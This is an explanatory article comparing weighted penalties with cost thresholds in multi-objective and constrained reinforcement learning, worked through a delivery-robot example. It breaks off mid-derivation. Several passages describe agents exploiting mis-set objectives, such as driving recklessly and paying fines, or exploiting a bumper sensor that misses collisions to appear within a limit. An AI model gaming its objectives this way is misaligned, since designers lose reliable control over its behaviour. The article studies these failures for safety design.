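# Constraints or weights: two ways to give a reinforcement learning agent several objectives

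## Two ways to state several objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to events, such as one point for each parcel a robot delivers. Many tasks have more than one objective. For example, a self-driving car should arrive quickly and avoid hitting anything. Its designer can combine both objectives in a single reward by subtracting a fixed penalty for each collision. Alternatively, the designer can leave collisions out of the reward, count them separately, and set a limit on the count.

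### Rewards, policies and returns

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines a finite MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on anything that happened earlier. For a delivery robot, the state might include its position, its speed and the obstacles around it, and the actions might be steering and acceleration commands.

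A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the history that led there.

The return of a policy is the expected total reward that it collects:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right].$$

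The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, such as a working day, designers often add up the rewards without discounting. In an ordinary discounted MDP, with one reward and no constraints, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, so the agent never needs to randomize or remember the past.

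### Costs, weights and thresholds

A cost is a signal, separate from the reward, that counts something unwanted. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) uses the simplest kind in its experiments, a cost that is 1 at any time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ is defined in the same way as the return, with the cost in place of the reward. With k kinds of cost, there are k such totals, $J_{c_1}$ to $J_{c_k}$.

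In the weighted formulation the designer fixes a weight λ_i ≥ 0 for each cost before training and asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i J_{c_i}(\pi).$$

This is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so if the reward and costs share a discount factor, the expression above equals the expected return of a single reward $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$. The designer can compute this reward at every step and use it with any standard algorithm. Roijers and colleagues call this operation linear scalarization, but they put a positive weight on every objective, including the main one, and make the weights sum to 1. Dividing their weights by the weight on the reward gives the form used here. For example, weights of 0.4 on deliveries and 0.6 on collisions give λ = 1.5. The division rescales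 every policy's score by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same.

In the constrained formulation the designer chooses a threshold d_i for each cost and asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, k.$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with added cost functions and thresholds. Some authors instead add rewards whose totals must reach given levels, as in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Multiplying the added signals and their thresholds by −1 turns one version into the other.

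A constrained problem has no solution if no policy meets all the thresholds. A weighted problem always has a best policy, at least in a finite discounted MDP, whatever the weights. This makes it easier to work with, but a designer who wants an unattainable level on some objective will still get a policy, without any warning that the level can't be reached.

Roijers and colleagues point out that constrained objectives take priority over the rest, so any policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that meets them all, however much reward it collects. With weights, by contrast, enough extra reward can make up for any amount of cost.

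### A delivery robot with three driving styles

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building and can drive in one of three styles, each of which is a complete policy. The reward is 1 per delivery and the cost is 1 per collision. Each day is a separate run without discounting, so $J_r$ is the expected number of deliveries a day and $J_c$ is the expected number of collisions a day.

| Style | Deliveries a day ($J_r$) | Collisions a day ($J_c$) | Score with weight 1.5 | Within a threshold of 1? |
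|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | Yes |
| Medium | 8 | 1 | 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 | Yes |
| Fast | 10 | 3 | 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 | No |

A weight of 1.5 treats each collision as a loss of one and a half deliveries, which makes the medium style best, with a score of 6.5. A threshold of 1 excludes the fast style, and medium makes more deliveries than slow, so medium is best under both methods.

They rank the other two differently, however. With the weight, fast (5.5) ranks above slow (4), but with the threshold it ranks below, because it breaks the constraint and its ten deliveries cannot make up for that. If the medium style were unavailable and the robot had to drive in a single style all day, the two designers would choose different styles.

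The robot may also pick its style at random each morning. If it drives slowly with probability $p_s$, at medium speed with probability $p_m$ and fast with probability $p_f$, its expected deliveries and collisions are the averages of the three rows, weighted by those probabilities. Under the weighted formulation with a weight of 1.5, randomizing cannot raise the best achievable score, because the expected score of any mixture is an average of 4, 6.5 and 5.5 and cannot exceed 6.5.

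Under the threshold the check takes one more line. The probabilities sum to 1, so expected deliveries are

$$4p_s + 8p_m + 10p_f = 4 + 4p_m + 6p_f,$$

and the constraint is $p_m + 3p_f \le 1$. Replacing $p_m$ by its largest allowed value, $1 - 3p_f$, shows that deliveries are at most $8 - 6p_f$. That is 8 when the robot never drives fast, and less otherwise. The medium style every day is therefore still the only optimum, and occasional fast days balanced by slow ones do worse. Driving slowly on two days in three and fast on the third, for example, also averages one collision a day but only six deliveries.

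A constrained problem can lack a solution. If the same robot had only the medium and fast styles and the threshold were 0.5, no mixture of the two would meet the constraint, because every mixture averages between 1 and 3 collisions. A designer who instead used a heavy weight, say 100, would get the medium style and would have to check the collision count to notice that it was twice the intended level.

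### The Pareto front

Without a weight or a threshold, there is often no single best policy, but some policies are still worse than others. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on the return and every cost, and strictly better on at least one of them. The Pareto front is the set of return and cost combinations achieved by policies that no other policy dominates. A policy on the front can be improved on one of these measures only by making it worse on another.

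All three driving styles are on the front because each step up in speed brings more deliveries but also more collisions. The even mixture of slow and fast is not on the front, since it averages 7 deliveries and 1.5 collisions and the medium style is better on both counts. The even mixtures of slow and medium (6 deliveries, 0.5 collisions) and of medium and fast (9 deliveries, 2 collisions) are both on the front. If deliveries are plotted against collisions, the whole front is a line from slow to fast with a single bend at medium.

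A solution of the constrained problem may not lie on the front. *A Multiobjective Approach for Sector Duration Optimization in Stereotactic Radiosurgery Treatment Planning* (2021) gives the standard warning that such a solution may be only weakly efficient, meaning that no alternative is better in every objective, though one may be better in some without being worse in any. Suppose the robot had a fourth, reckless style with 10 deliveries and 4 collisions. A threshold of 5 collisions would admit both reckless and fast. They would tie at 10 deliveries, so either would count as an optimum, although fast dominates reckless. With a single cost, choosing the lowest-cost policy among those that tie removes the problem.

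### Where the formulations come from

Both ideas are older than their use in reinforcement learning. In multi-objective optimization, the study of problems with several competing goals, the first is called the weighting or weighted-sum method. The second is called the ε-constraint method, which keeps one objective as the target and sets a bound ε_i on each of the others. The radiosurgery paper traces this method to a 1971 publication by Haimes and colleagues.

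Weights and constraints at first served a somewhat different purpose from the one a robot designer has. Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, class both among the methods in which the decision maker states a preference only after seeing the solutions. The analyst solves the problem many times with different weights or bounds, and the decision maker chooses from the resulting part of the Pareto front. *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026), a control-engineering paper, still takes this approach. It divides the range of each bounded objective into equal intervals and solves one subproblem for every combination of bounds, partly because this requires no weights in advance. Each further objective multiplies the number of subproblems. When each subproblem is a full training run, this takes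 a lot of computation, so a designer who needs only one policy has good reason to choose a single set of weights or thresholds at the start.

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) is the standard reference for sequential decisions with constraints. In the book, a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimizes one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. Altman gave a unified treatment of a problem that others had already studied (Roijers and colleagues also cite a 1995 paper by Feinberg and Shwartz), and later work on constrained reinforcement learning uses his formulation of the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

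Reinforcement learning researchers have long usually used a single reward, in line with Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximizing the expected sum of one scalar reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Someone who accepts the hypothesis would expect every constrained problem to have an equivalent with one reward. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, constrained problems directly contradict the reading that one reward function suffices for every problem, but whether a clever choice of reward can reproduce them is a separate question.

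In November 2019 Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism for safe exploration, the problem of keeping an agent from doing harm while it learns by trial and error. They argued that designers should specify safety separately from task performance and that constraints are a natural way to do so, but they did not recommend a particular algorithm. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes the appeal of constraints as choosing outcomes instead of trade-offs. The researchers also released a set of test environments, likewise called Safety Gym, in which simulated robots move through cluttered spaces to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes. Eighteen of the environments contain hazards and report reward and cost separately. The designer chooses the threshold.

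### What "safe" means under a threshold

In much of this literature, a policy is safe if its expected total cost is within the threshold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) review seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and describe this as one of the most popular. Some of the others require the limit to hold at every step or with certainty. This formulation is popular partly because the total cost has the same form as a return, so the two can be added and the standard tools applied to the sum.

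A constraint on an expected value is weaker than the everyday word "constraint" suggests. A limit of one expected collision a day allows a day with five collisions if enough other days have none. A robot that drives slowly on two days in three, with no collisions, and fast on the third, with an average of three, also meets the limit. A designer who cares about the worst day rather than the average needs a different constraint.

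The definition also does not cover the period of learning. A CMDP determines which policies are acceptable and which of those is best, but Ray and colleagues stress that it does not by itself provide a way to explore without breaking the constraints. An agent that ends up with an acceptable policy may have had many collisions while learning it. Guarantees of safety during training are rare. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists 17 works that learn by interacting with the environment under an expected-cost threshold. Five have a proof only that the policy is safe once training has converged. Another, by Bura and colleagues in 2022, has a proof that covers training as well. The remaining eleven have neither.

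Ray and colleagues propose the cost rate, which is the total cost the agent incurs during training divided by the number of steps it takes. Multiplying the cost rate by the average length of a run gives the average cost per run, which can be compared directly with the threshold. If the delivery robot had 600 collisions in 300 days of training, it averaged two a day, double a threshold of 1, even if it finished as a medium-speed driver that met the threshold exactly. Ray and colleagues concede that the measure hides some things. Training that swings between very safe and very dangerous behaviour can have the same cost rate as steady training, though few people would find it as acceptable.

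## What a designer must know to choose a threshold or a weight

A designer who has decided that one collision a day is acceptable can set that number as a threshold before training begins. To get the same result with a weight, the designer has to predict how the robot will respond to it, which depends on the driving styles the robot can learn. This is the main argument for thresholds. A designer who knows what a collision costs to repair, but has no particular number of collisions in mind, can set the weight directly and would have to predict the robot's behavior to choose an equivalent threshold.

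### Choosing outcomes instead of trade-offs

Ray and colleagues begin with safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm. A constraint expresses a requirement of the same form. With a single reward, the designer must instead choose a trade-off between solving the task and avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues object that no invertible map connects the desired level of safety to the correct trade-off, or at least none that the designer could check before running the algorithm. A penalty that is too small makes the agent unsafe, and one that is too large may keep it from learning anything.

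The delivery robot illustrates such a map. With a weight of λ, the slow, medium and fast styles score 4, 8 − λ and 10 − 3λ. Medium beats slow if λ is below 4, and it beats fast if λ is above 1, so any weight between 1 and 4 gives one collision a day. A weight just below 1 gives three collisions, and a weight just above 4 gives none but halves the deliveries. (The limits 4 and 1 are the slopes of the Pareto front on either side of medium.) A designer who has the table of driving styles can easily calculate these limits. But before training, nobody knows which styles the robot will learn or how many collisions each will involve, so the designer has to try one weight after another.

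OpenAI illustrates the argument with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay per trip is high enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines, and the researchers had seen unconstrained agents behave this way. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate. The fine still trades trips against collisions, but the algorithm sets it by observing the car's collisions, so the designer does not have to guess it.

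According to Ray and colleagues, there is generally a saturation point at which a system meets its safety requirement and reducing the cost further no longer makes it usefully safer. A robot that must keep a metre away from people, for instance, is not much safer at ten metres. The threshold marks this point. With a weight, the agent gains just as much from removing the last unit of cost as from removing the first.

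They also conjecture, without testing it, that cost functions carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling widgets may be of little use for assembling anything else, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. This conjecture supports keeping costs separate from the reward, which a designer can do under either formulation. The weight is harder to carry over than the cost, because its effect depends on the size of the rewards in the new task.

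### Doubling the pay

Suppose the robot's designer doubles the reward for each delivery and leaves everything else alone.

| Style | Return at double pay | Collisions a day | Score with weight 1.5 | Within a threshold of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 8 | 0 | 8 | Yes |
| Medium | 16 | 1 | 14.5 | Yes |
| Fast | 20 | 3 | 15.5 | No |

After every reward is doubled, the weight of 1.5 selects fast instead of medium, and collisions rise from one a day to three. The doubling has the same effect as halving the weight to 0.75, which is below the limit of 1 calculated above. The designer would need a weight between 2 and 8 to get the medium style back. With a threshold of 1, medium is still the best policy that meets the constraint, because the constraint involves only collisions and doubling all the returns doesn't change their order.

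Whether this favours thresholds depends on why the reward changed. If a programmer rescaled it to make training run more smoothly, the deliveries and collisions themselves are no different, so the two extra collisions are a mistake. But if customers now pay twice as much per delivery and a collision costs the same to repair as before, fast driving brings in 4 more units of reward for 3 units of extra damage, and the robot with the threshold misses out on a profit. The example supports thresholds only if the limit on collisions should hold regardless of what deliveries earn. Most designers would probably accept that for collisions that injure people, but they might not for collisions that only scratch paint.

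Other changes require a new threshold but not a new weight. If the robot works two shifts instead of one, each driving style makes twice as many deliveries and has twice as many collisions. All the weighted scores double, so a weight of 1.5 still selects medium speed. But a threshold of one collision a day now rules out driving at medium speed all day, which would cause two. The robot can at best drive slowly on half the days and at medium speed on the other half, which averages 12 deliveries a day instead of 16. The designer should have set a limit per shift or per hour.

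### An allowance that the robot uses up

A threshold gives the agent no reason to stay well below it. Suppose the robot learns a fourth style, smooth driving, with 9.9 deliveries and 0.1 collisions a day. This is nearly as productive as fast driving and far safer than medium driving. A designer who set a threshold of 1 with medium driving in mind would presumably be happy for the robot to drive smoothly every day.

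The constrained optimum is different. Smooth driving leaves 0.9 collisions of the allowance unspent, and the robot can use them to make slightly more deliveries by sometimes driving fast. If it drives fast with probability p and smoothly otherwise, the constraint is

$$3p + 0.1(1-p) \le 1, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le \frac{0.9}{2.9} \approx 0.31.$$

At p = 0.31 the robot makes 9.9 + 0.1 × 0.31 ≈ 9.93 deliveries a day. Compared with driving smoothly every day, it makes 0.031 more deliveries a day but collisions rise from 0.1 to 1, which is about 29 more collisions for each additional delivery. With a weight of 1.5, smooth driving scores 9.75 and fast driving 5.5, so the robot drives smoothly every day and collisions stay at 0.1.

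This follows from the saturation property. If one collision a day were as harmless as none, the robot would be right to make the extra deliveries. Usually, though, a limit is the most that someone will tolerate, and fewer collisions would be better. The designer can lower the threshold to 0.1, but only after finding out that the smooth style exists. A simpler solution is to keep the threshold and also subtract a small multiple of the cost from the reward. In this example, any weight above about 0.034 (0.1 deliveries divided by 2.9 collisions) stops the robot from mixing in fast driving. A weight of 0.1 would work, and the designer doesn't have to choose it very carefully because the threshold still rules out the really bad outcomes.

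*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a related example, in which the agent must reach a goal at the lowest possible cost. It starts at A or B with equal probability. From A it can choose a cost of 10 or 20, and from B a cost of 30 or 0. The right solution chooses 10 from A and 30 from B, for an average cost of 20. Suppose the designer sets the threshold at 20. Because the rewards in the example do not favour only the right solution, the constrained optimum always chooses 20 from A. To stay within the threshold, it can then choose 30 from B only two times in three. Separate thresholds for A and B would solve the problem, but to set them the designer would need to know beforehand the lowest cost of reaching the goal from each place.

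### When there is a real price

A weight is the natural choice when both objectives convert into money. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine in which different policies produce different quantities of several minerals. Each mineral's weight is its price per kilo, and the weighted sum is the output's value. Similarly, if a delivery earns €4 and a collision costs €6 to repair, the robot's weight is 6/4 = 1.5. The owner can calculate this without knowing anything about driving styles, and the weight needs no adjustment if the robot later discovers smooth driving.

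The designer may not know the price before training. For example, a public transport operator may have to balance travel times against pollution, for which it buys credits on an open market. The price of credits changes daily, and computing a new plan every day may take too long. The operator can instead compute a set of policies in advance that includes the best one for any price, and choose from the set each morning.

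In other cases no one can say how much one objective is worth in terms of another. A new train line might make the system more efficient but obstruct a beautiful view, and a committee whose members disagree may have to decide. Roijers and colleagues accept that one could in principle estimate the view's value from the fall in nearby house prices, but they object that choosing weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They would rather show the committee a range of policies and let it pick one.

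This objection also applies to thresholds if the designer sets them before training. A committee that caps pollution without knowing how the cap will affect travel times is also making a hypothetical choice. It doesn't have to state an exchange rate, but its members may still regret the cap when they see its effect on travel times.

### Thresholds that are hard to set

Sometimes a regulation or a customer supplies the threshold. Otherwise, it can be as arbitrary as a weight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a single cost threshold of 20 to six simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning. An algorithm with access to the true cost reached a return of 23.5 when moving to a goal, but only 1.8 when pushing a box and 2.6 when pressing buttons. All four algorithms compared did about equally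 badly on the last two tasks, which the paper calls a collapse. It recommends setting each task's threshold according to its difficulty, so that the constraint is neither too loose nor too tight.

Setting thresholds by what agents can achieve is sensible for comparing algorithms, since researchers learn very little from a task that every algorithm fails. It is a questionable way to set a safety requirement, because people do not accept more injuries when a task is difficult. The designer also has to train some agents first, which is the trial and error that thresholds are supposed to avoid.

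The right threshold can also vary with the circumstances. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) points out that the safe limit for avoiding collisions on the same road may be unclear in extreme weather, in poor visibility or after an unexpected traffic incident, and that nobody knows the safety thresholds of a new drug. It proposes treating thresholds as random quantities that the agent estimates from samples as it learns. In the original argument, by contrast, the designer knew the outcome from the start.

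### Thresholds as frequencies

Expressing thresholds as frequencies can make them easier to choose. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) does this for computer-controlled characters in video games. The researchers, working at the games company Ubisoft's research lab, La Forge, were less interested in safety than in how much work it takes a designer to get a character to behave as intended.

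Their starting point was that a threshold on a total cost can be hard to choose by intuition. They mention an earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues, who first had to train an agent without constraints to see what range of costs was typical. Their own remedy is to allow only costs of 0 or 1, called indicator costs, like those of Ray and colleagues but for any event that the designer chooses. The expected discounted cost is then

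$$J_c(\pi) = Z \cdot \Pr(\text{event}), \qquad Z = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t,$$

where the probability refers to a time step drawn at random from the agent's behaviour, with earlier steps more likely if there is discounting. Dividing both sides of the constraint $J_c \le d$ by Z turns the threshold into a number between 0 and 1, namely the largest share of time steps at which the event may happen. With γ = 0.9 and a long run, Z is close to 10, so a threshold of 1 on the discounted total means 10% of the time. Few designers could guess the first number, but anyone can understand the second. In practice the researchers took a plain average over recent time steps, without discounting.

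Ray and colleagues set the threshold on the total for a whole run. A limit on frequency doesn't depend on the run's length, so it avoids the problem of the robot with two shifts. The designer can also easily require an event instead of forbidding it, by swapping the indicator's 0s and 1s. Turning a penalty into a bonus, however, can have side effects, because an agent that collects bonuses may put off finishing the task, and one that collects penalties may try to end it early.

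In the first environment, Arena, the character has to walk to a green tile. OpenWorld is a much larger map with buildings, mountains, tunnels and pads that throw the character into the air. The researchers set the following limits.

| Event | Limit in Arena | Limit in OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking at a marker | 10% of the time | 10% of the time |
| Not on the ground | 40% | 40% |
| Standing in lava | 1% | 0.1% |
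| Below the minimum energy level | 1% | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% | Not used |
| Reaching the goal | At least 99% of runs | At least 80% of runs |

To see how a designer would fare with weights, Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each weight in Arena, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent for every combination for 3 million time steps. When the only requirement was to look at the marker, all seven agents met it and many also performed well. When they added the limit on lava, which gets in the way of the main task much more, two of the 49 combinations produced agents that met both requirements and performed well. When they also added the energy requirement, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met all three requirements and performed well.

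They then trained agents on thresholds, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. The agents met each of the five behavioural requirements when trained on one at a time. An agent trained on all five together also met them, but it failed at the task. It had settled into a trivial behaviour that it could hardly leave without breaking a constraint. When they added success as a further constraint (the last row of the table), the agent reached the goal and stayed within the limits. It learned fastest when the weight on this constraint also applied to the main reward. The same method worked in OpenWorld with four behavioural constraints, although training took up to 50 million steps.

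The 343 failed runs add up to about a billion time steps, against 10 million for one run with five constraints. The comparison is not quite even, because each run in the grid search had less than a third of the training time of the constrained run, and some of the weights might have worked in a longer run. The search also tried only seven values per weight, which leaves wide gaps, and the researchers concede that expert knowledge or a better search strategy can reduce the work. The thresholds, too, succeeded only after the researchers had added one for the task itself. Still, these caveats don't easily explain the trend from one requirement to three, since a much smaller share of the possible combinations will work when a designer has to get several weights right at once.

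The same paper tests a threshold that is impossible to meet. For the first 7.5 million steps, the agent was never allowed to touch the ground. The weight on this constraint grew without limit, and the agent's performance collapsed. When the researchers rescaled the weights so that they always summed to 1, training remained stable. A designer may therefore discover that a threshold is infeasible through a failed training run.

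Two years later, Roy reviewed the method in his doctoral thesis, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). He acknowledges that an indicator may not conveniently capture every aspect of behaviour, and that training takes longer because the algorithm also has to find the weights. But he found that the time saved on redesigning the reward outweighed the extra training time, and he recommends constraints as the default way to specify a task. In another chapter, on designing drug molecules, he required each molecule to have a particular balance of properties, but some of the balances were unattainable. A model with an unattainable target receives no reward and produces molecules of little interest. He expects unattainable targets to become more common as the number of objectives grows.

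### The debate in deep learning

The same choice comes up whenever someone trains a neural network to meet a requirement, with or without reinforcement learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties, which are weights, are often the wrong default when the requirement is non-negotiable. One of their arguments is that in some problems no weight leads to the constrained solution because of the shape of the Pareto front. The other two concern what the designer has to know and state.

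They argue that a weight has no meaning on its own. It relates two quantities that may have different units, its effect is hard to predict even within one task, and a value that works for one network may fail for another. In one example, at least half of a network's connections had to be zero. Finding a suitable weight took seven complete training runs, two to establish a range and five to narrow it down, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one. In a second experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target, though they acknowledge that a finer search might well have found one that worked. The algorithm that adjusts its own weight also requires a setting, the speed at which the weight changes, but 15 of the 20 values tried for it worked.

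Thresholds have units and describe the result, so Ramirez and colleagues expect them to transfer more naturally between tasks than weights. The collapse in the box-pushing and button-pressing tasks suggests that this is true only of some thresholds. A legal limit on emissions stays the same when the engine changes, but researchers choose a cost limit of 20 in a simulator because it suits the task.

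The remaining argument for thresholds is accountability. Raising a threshold visibly changes the problem, but lowering a weight relaxes the requirement just as much and can look like routine tuning. For example, a team might set out to make a classifier treat two groups equally, lower the weight on equal treatment a little to gain accuracy, and then report only the accuracy. If the team states a limit, anyone can check whether the model meets it. This is a good reason to state a limit but a weaker reason to train with one, since a team can train with weights, publish its limit and test the finished model against it.

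Ramirez and colleagues respond to five objections. They concede that penalties are simple, fit standard training software and often give acceptable results, while constrained training can oscillate or fail to converge. A model that meets a constraint on its training data may also break it on new data, although they note that penalties do not prevent this either. They agree that a penalty is better when the designer merely wants to discourage something or when no clear threshold exists, because a constraint would then impose a stricter cutoff than the problem warrants.

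These concessions leave little to dispute with someone who prefers weights for a mine or a transport company. The designer still has to decide whether a given cost is a requirement or a preference. Roy contrasts a rule such as being on time, which allows some tolerance, with a rule against killing. A single cost can also combine both. The delivery robot's collisions might include bumps against walls, which lead to repair bills, and collisions with people, which no amount of money makes acceptable. The designer can split these into two costs, with a weight on hitting walls and a threshold on hitting people.

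### When the cost function is wrong

All of this assumes that the cost measures what the designer cares about. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that it may not. Alignment researchers, who try to get agents to act as their users intend, know many cases in which a reward that looked correct led to unsafe behaviour. A constrained agent needs a reward and usually one or more cost functions, and each of these can be wrong. The critics conclude that constraints only move the alignment problem elsewhere.

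Suppose the delivery robot's bumper sensor misses half of all collisions, so it registers 0.5 a day at medium speed and 1.5 at fast speed. With a threshold of 1, the robot can alternate between the two speeds and appear to meet the limit while having two real collisions a day. With a weight of 1.5, medium scores 7.25 and fast 7.75, so the robot always drives fast and has three real collisions a day. A weight of 3 would have kept it at medium speed, because missing half the collisions halves the effective weight to 1.5. Neither formulation corrects the sensor error, and which one it affects more depends on the numbers.

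In their reply, Ray and colleagues argue that constraints are compatible with the main approach to the problem, not that they solve it. That approach is to learn what people want from data such as their comparisons of different behaviours, and the same techniques can learn a cost function. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that dividing the specification into things to do and things to avoid makes it easier to learn, because the algorithm has fewer possibilities to search.

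Researchers have since tried to learn constraints from feedback. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) takes the threshold as known but argues that writing a cost function that penalizes all unsafe behaviour can be infeasible. Its algorithm, RLSF, learns a cost of 0 or 1 from an outside evaluator's feedback. In *TraCeS* (2025), the agent sees neither the cost nor the threshold and learns the constraint only from labels that mark whole runs as acceptable or unacceptable. In the experiments, a hidden cost and threshold generated those labels, so they were perfectly consistent, which human judgements may not be.

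*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* compares three methods that learn the cost with an algorithm that has the true cost. In the goal-reaching task, with a cost threshold of 20, the algorithm with the true cost reached a return of 23.5 at a cost of 20.7. The paper's own method came close, with a return of 23.4 and a cost of 18.5. RLSF was far too cautious, with a return of 5.8 and a cost of 8.2, while PPO-BT exceeded the threshold by about a third, with a return of 24.3 and a cost of 27. A comparison by researchers who had not designed any of the methods would be useful. Even so, the results support the first part of the reply, since an agent can learn a usable cost from data. They also support the critics' concern, because two of the three learned costs led to behaviour far from the designer's limit.

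## Why both formulations reach the same Pareto front

In the delivery robot's first example, a weight of 1.5 and a threshold of one collision a day both led to the medium style. More generally, any policy that is best for some weight is also best for some threshold. In a finite MDP whose agent may randomize, any policy that is best for an attainable threshold is also best for some weight. The proof of the first claim takes two lines and works for almost any optimization problem. The proof of the second is longer because it depends on how an MDP turns policies into returns and costs.

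### From weights to thresholds

Suppose a policy π* maximizes $J_r - \lambda J_c$ for some weight λ ≥ 0, and set the threshold at whatever cost this policy happens to have, $d = J_c(\pi^*)$. Then π* also solves the constrained problem. To see why, take any other policy π that meets the threshold, so that $J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi^*)$. It cannot have a higher weighted score than π*, and therefore

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi) \le J_r(\pi^*) - \lambda J_c(\pi^*),$$

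$$J_r(\pi) \le J_r(\pi^*) - \lambda\,[\,J_c(\pi^*) - J_c(\pi)\,] \le J_r(\pi^*).$$

The last step holds because neither λ nor the bracket is negative. So no policy within the threshold has a higher return than π*.

This argument goes back to Everett's *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963), which deals with dividing limited resources among independent activities. The result covers any real-valued objective over any set, with bounds on any finite number of other quantities. The proof doesn't assume convexity or use states or probabilities, so it also holds for a robot that must keep to one style all day, or for an agent whose policy is a neural network, as long as π* is the best of the allowed policies.

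With a weight of 0.5, the robot scores 4 for driving slow, 7.5 for medium and 8.5 for fast. Fast scores highest, so it must also be the best way to drive when at most three collisions a day are allowed. With a weight of 5, the scores are 4, 3 and −5, so slow is the best way to drive when no collisions are allowed.

Training rarely finds the exact maximum. If it stops at a policy whose score is ε below the best possible score, the same two lines show that no policy with the same cost or less can have a return more than ε higher. A designer who has trained with a weight can therefore measure the policy's cost and report the policy as nearly optimal for the constrained problem with that cost as the threshold.

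A positive weight also guarantees that π* is on the Pareto front. A policy that dominated π* would have at least as much return and at most as much cost, and be strictly better on at least one, so it would have a higher weighted score than π*. The guarantee fails when the weight is zero, because the reckless style, with 10 deliveries and 4 collisions, then ties with the fast style, which dominates it.

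The weakness of the argument is that the designer chooses the weight and only afterwards finds out the threshold. Everett called his method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, but he acknowledged that it may not solve every problem. Two years later, a letter in the same journal, *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"* (1965), disputed the name. In some simple non-convex problems, each weighted problem is easy to solve, but there is no apparent way to combine the answers into a reasonable approximation of the desired solution. The robot has the same difficulty if it must drive in one style all day, because its weights lead to 0, 1 or 3 collisions, but never 2. An agent that may randomize can combine the answers, which makes it possible to go from thresholds to weights.

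### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

That step starts with a different description of a policy. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, in expectation and with discounting:

$$\nu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the numbers add up to 1, so each of them is a share of the agent's discounted time. The return is then a weighted sum of these shares,

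$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

and the same formula with c in place of r gives the cost. If γ = 0.9 and the robot spends a fifth of its discounted time speeding past doors, at an average cost of 0.05 per step, this habit adds 10 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1 to $J_c$. Doubling the share of time would double the contribution. In mathematical terms, return and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure.

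Expected returns are not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose a robot must pass through two gates in a row to deliver a parcel, and at each gate it either goes through or turns back. If it goes through them with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it makes $p_1 p_2$ deliveries per trip on average. A robot that always turns back makes none, and one that always goes through makes one. Averaging these two policies at each gate gives $p_1 = p_2 = 1/2$, so the robot averages a quarter of a delivery per trip. If it instead tosses a fair coin before setting out and follows one policy for the whole trip, it averages half a delivery.

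The coin-tossing robot reaches the first gate on every trip and goes through on half of them. It reaches the second gate on half of its trips and always goes through. A robot with $p_1 = 1/2$ and $p_2 = 1$ reaches and goes through each gate equally often, so it also averages half a delivery per trip, without remembering a coin toss. Averaging the visits of two policies therefore gives the visits of another ordinary policy, though not the policy obtained by averaging their action probabilities.

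This works in general. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and let P(s | s′, a′) be the probability of moving there from s′ after action a′. Every occupancy measure x satisfies

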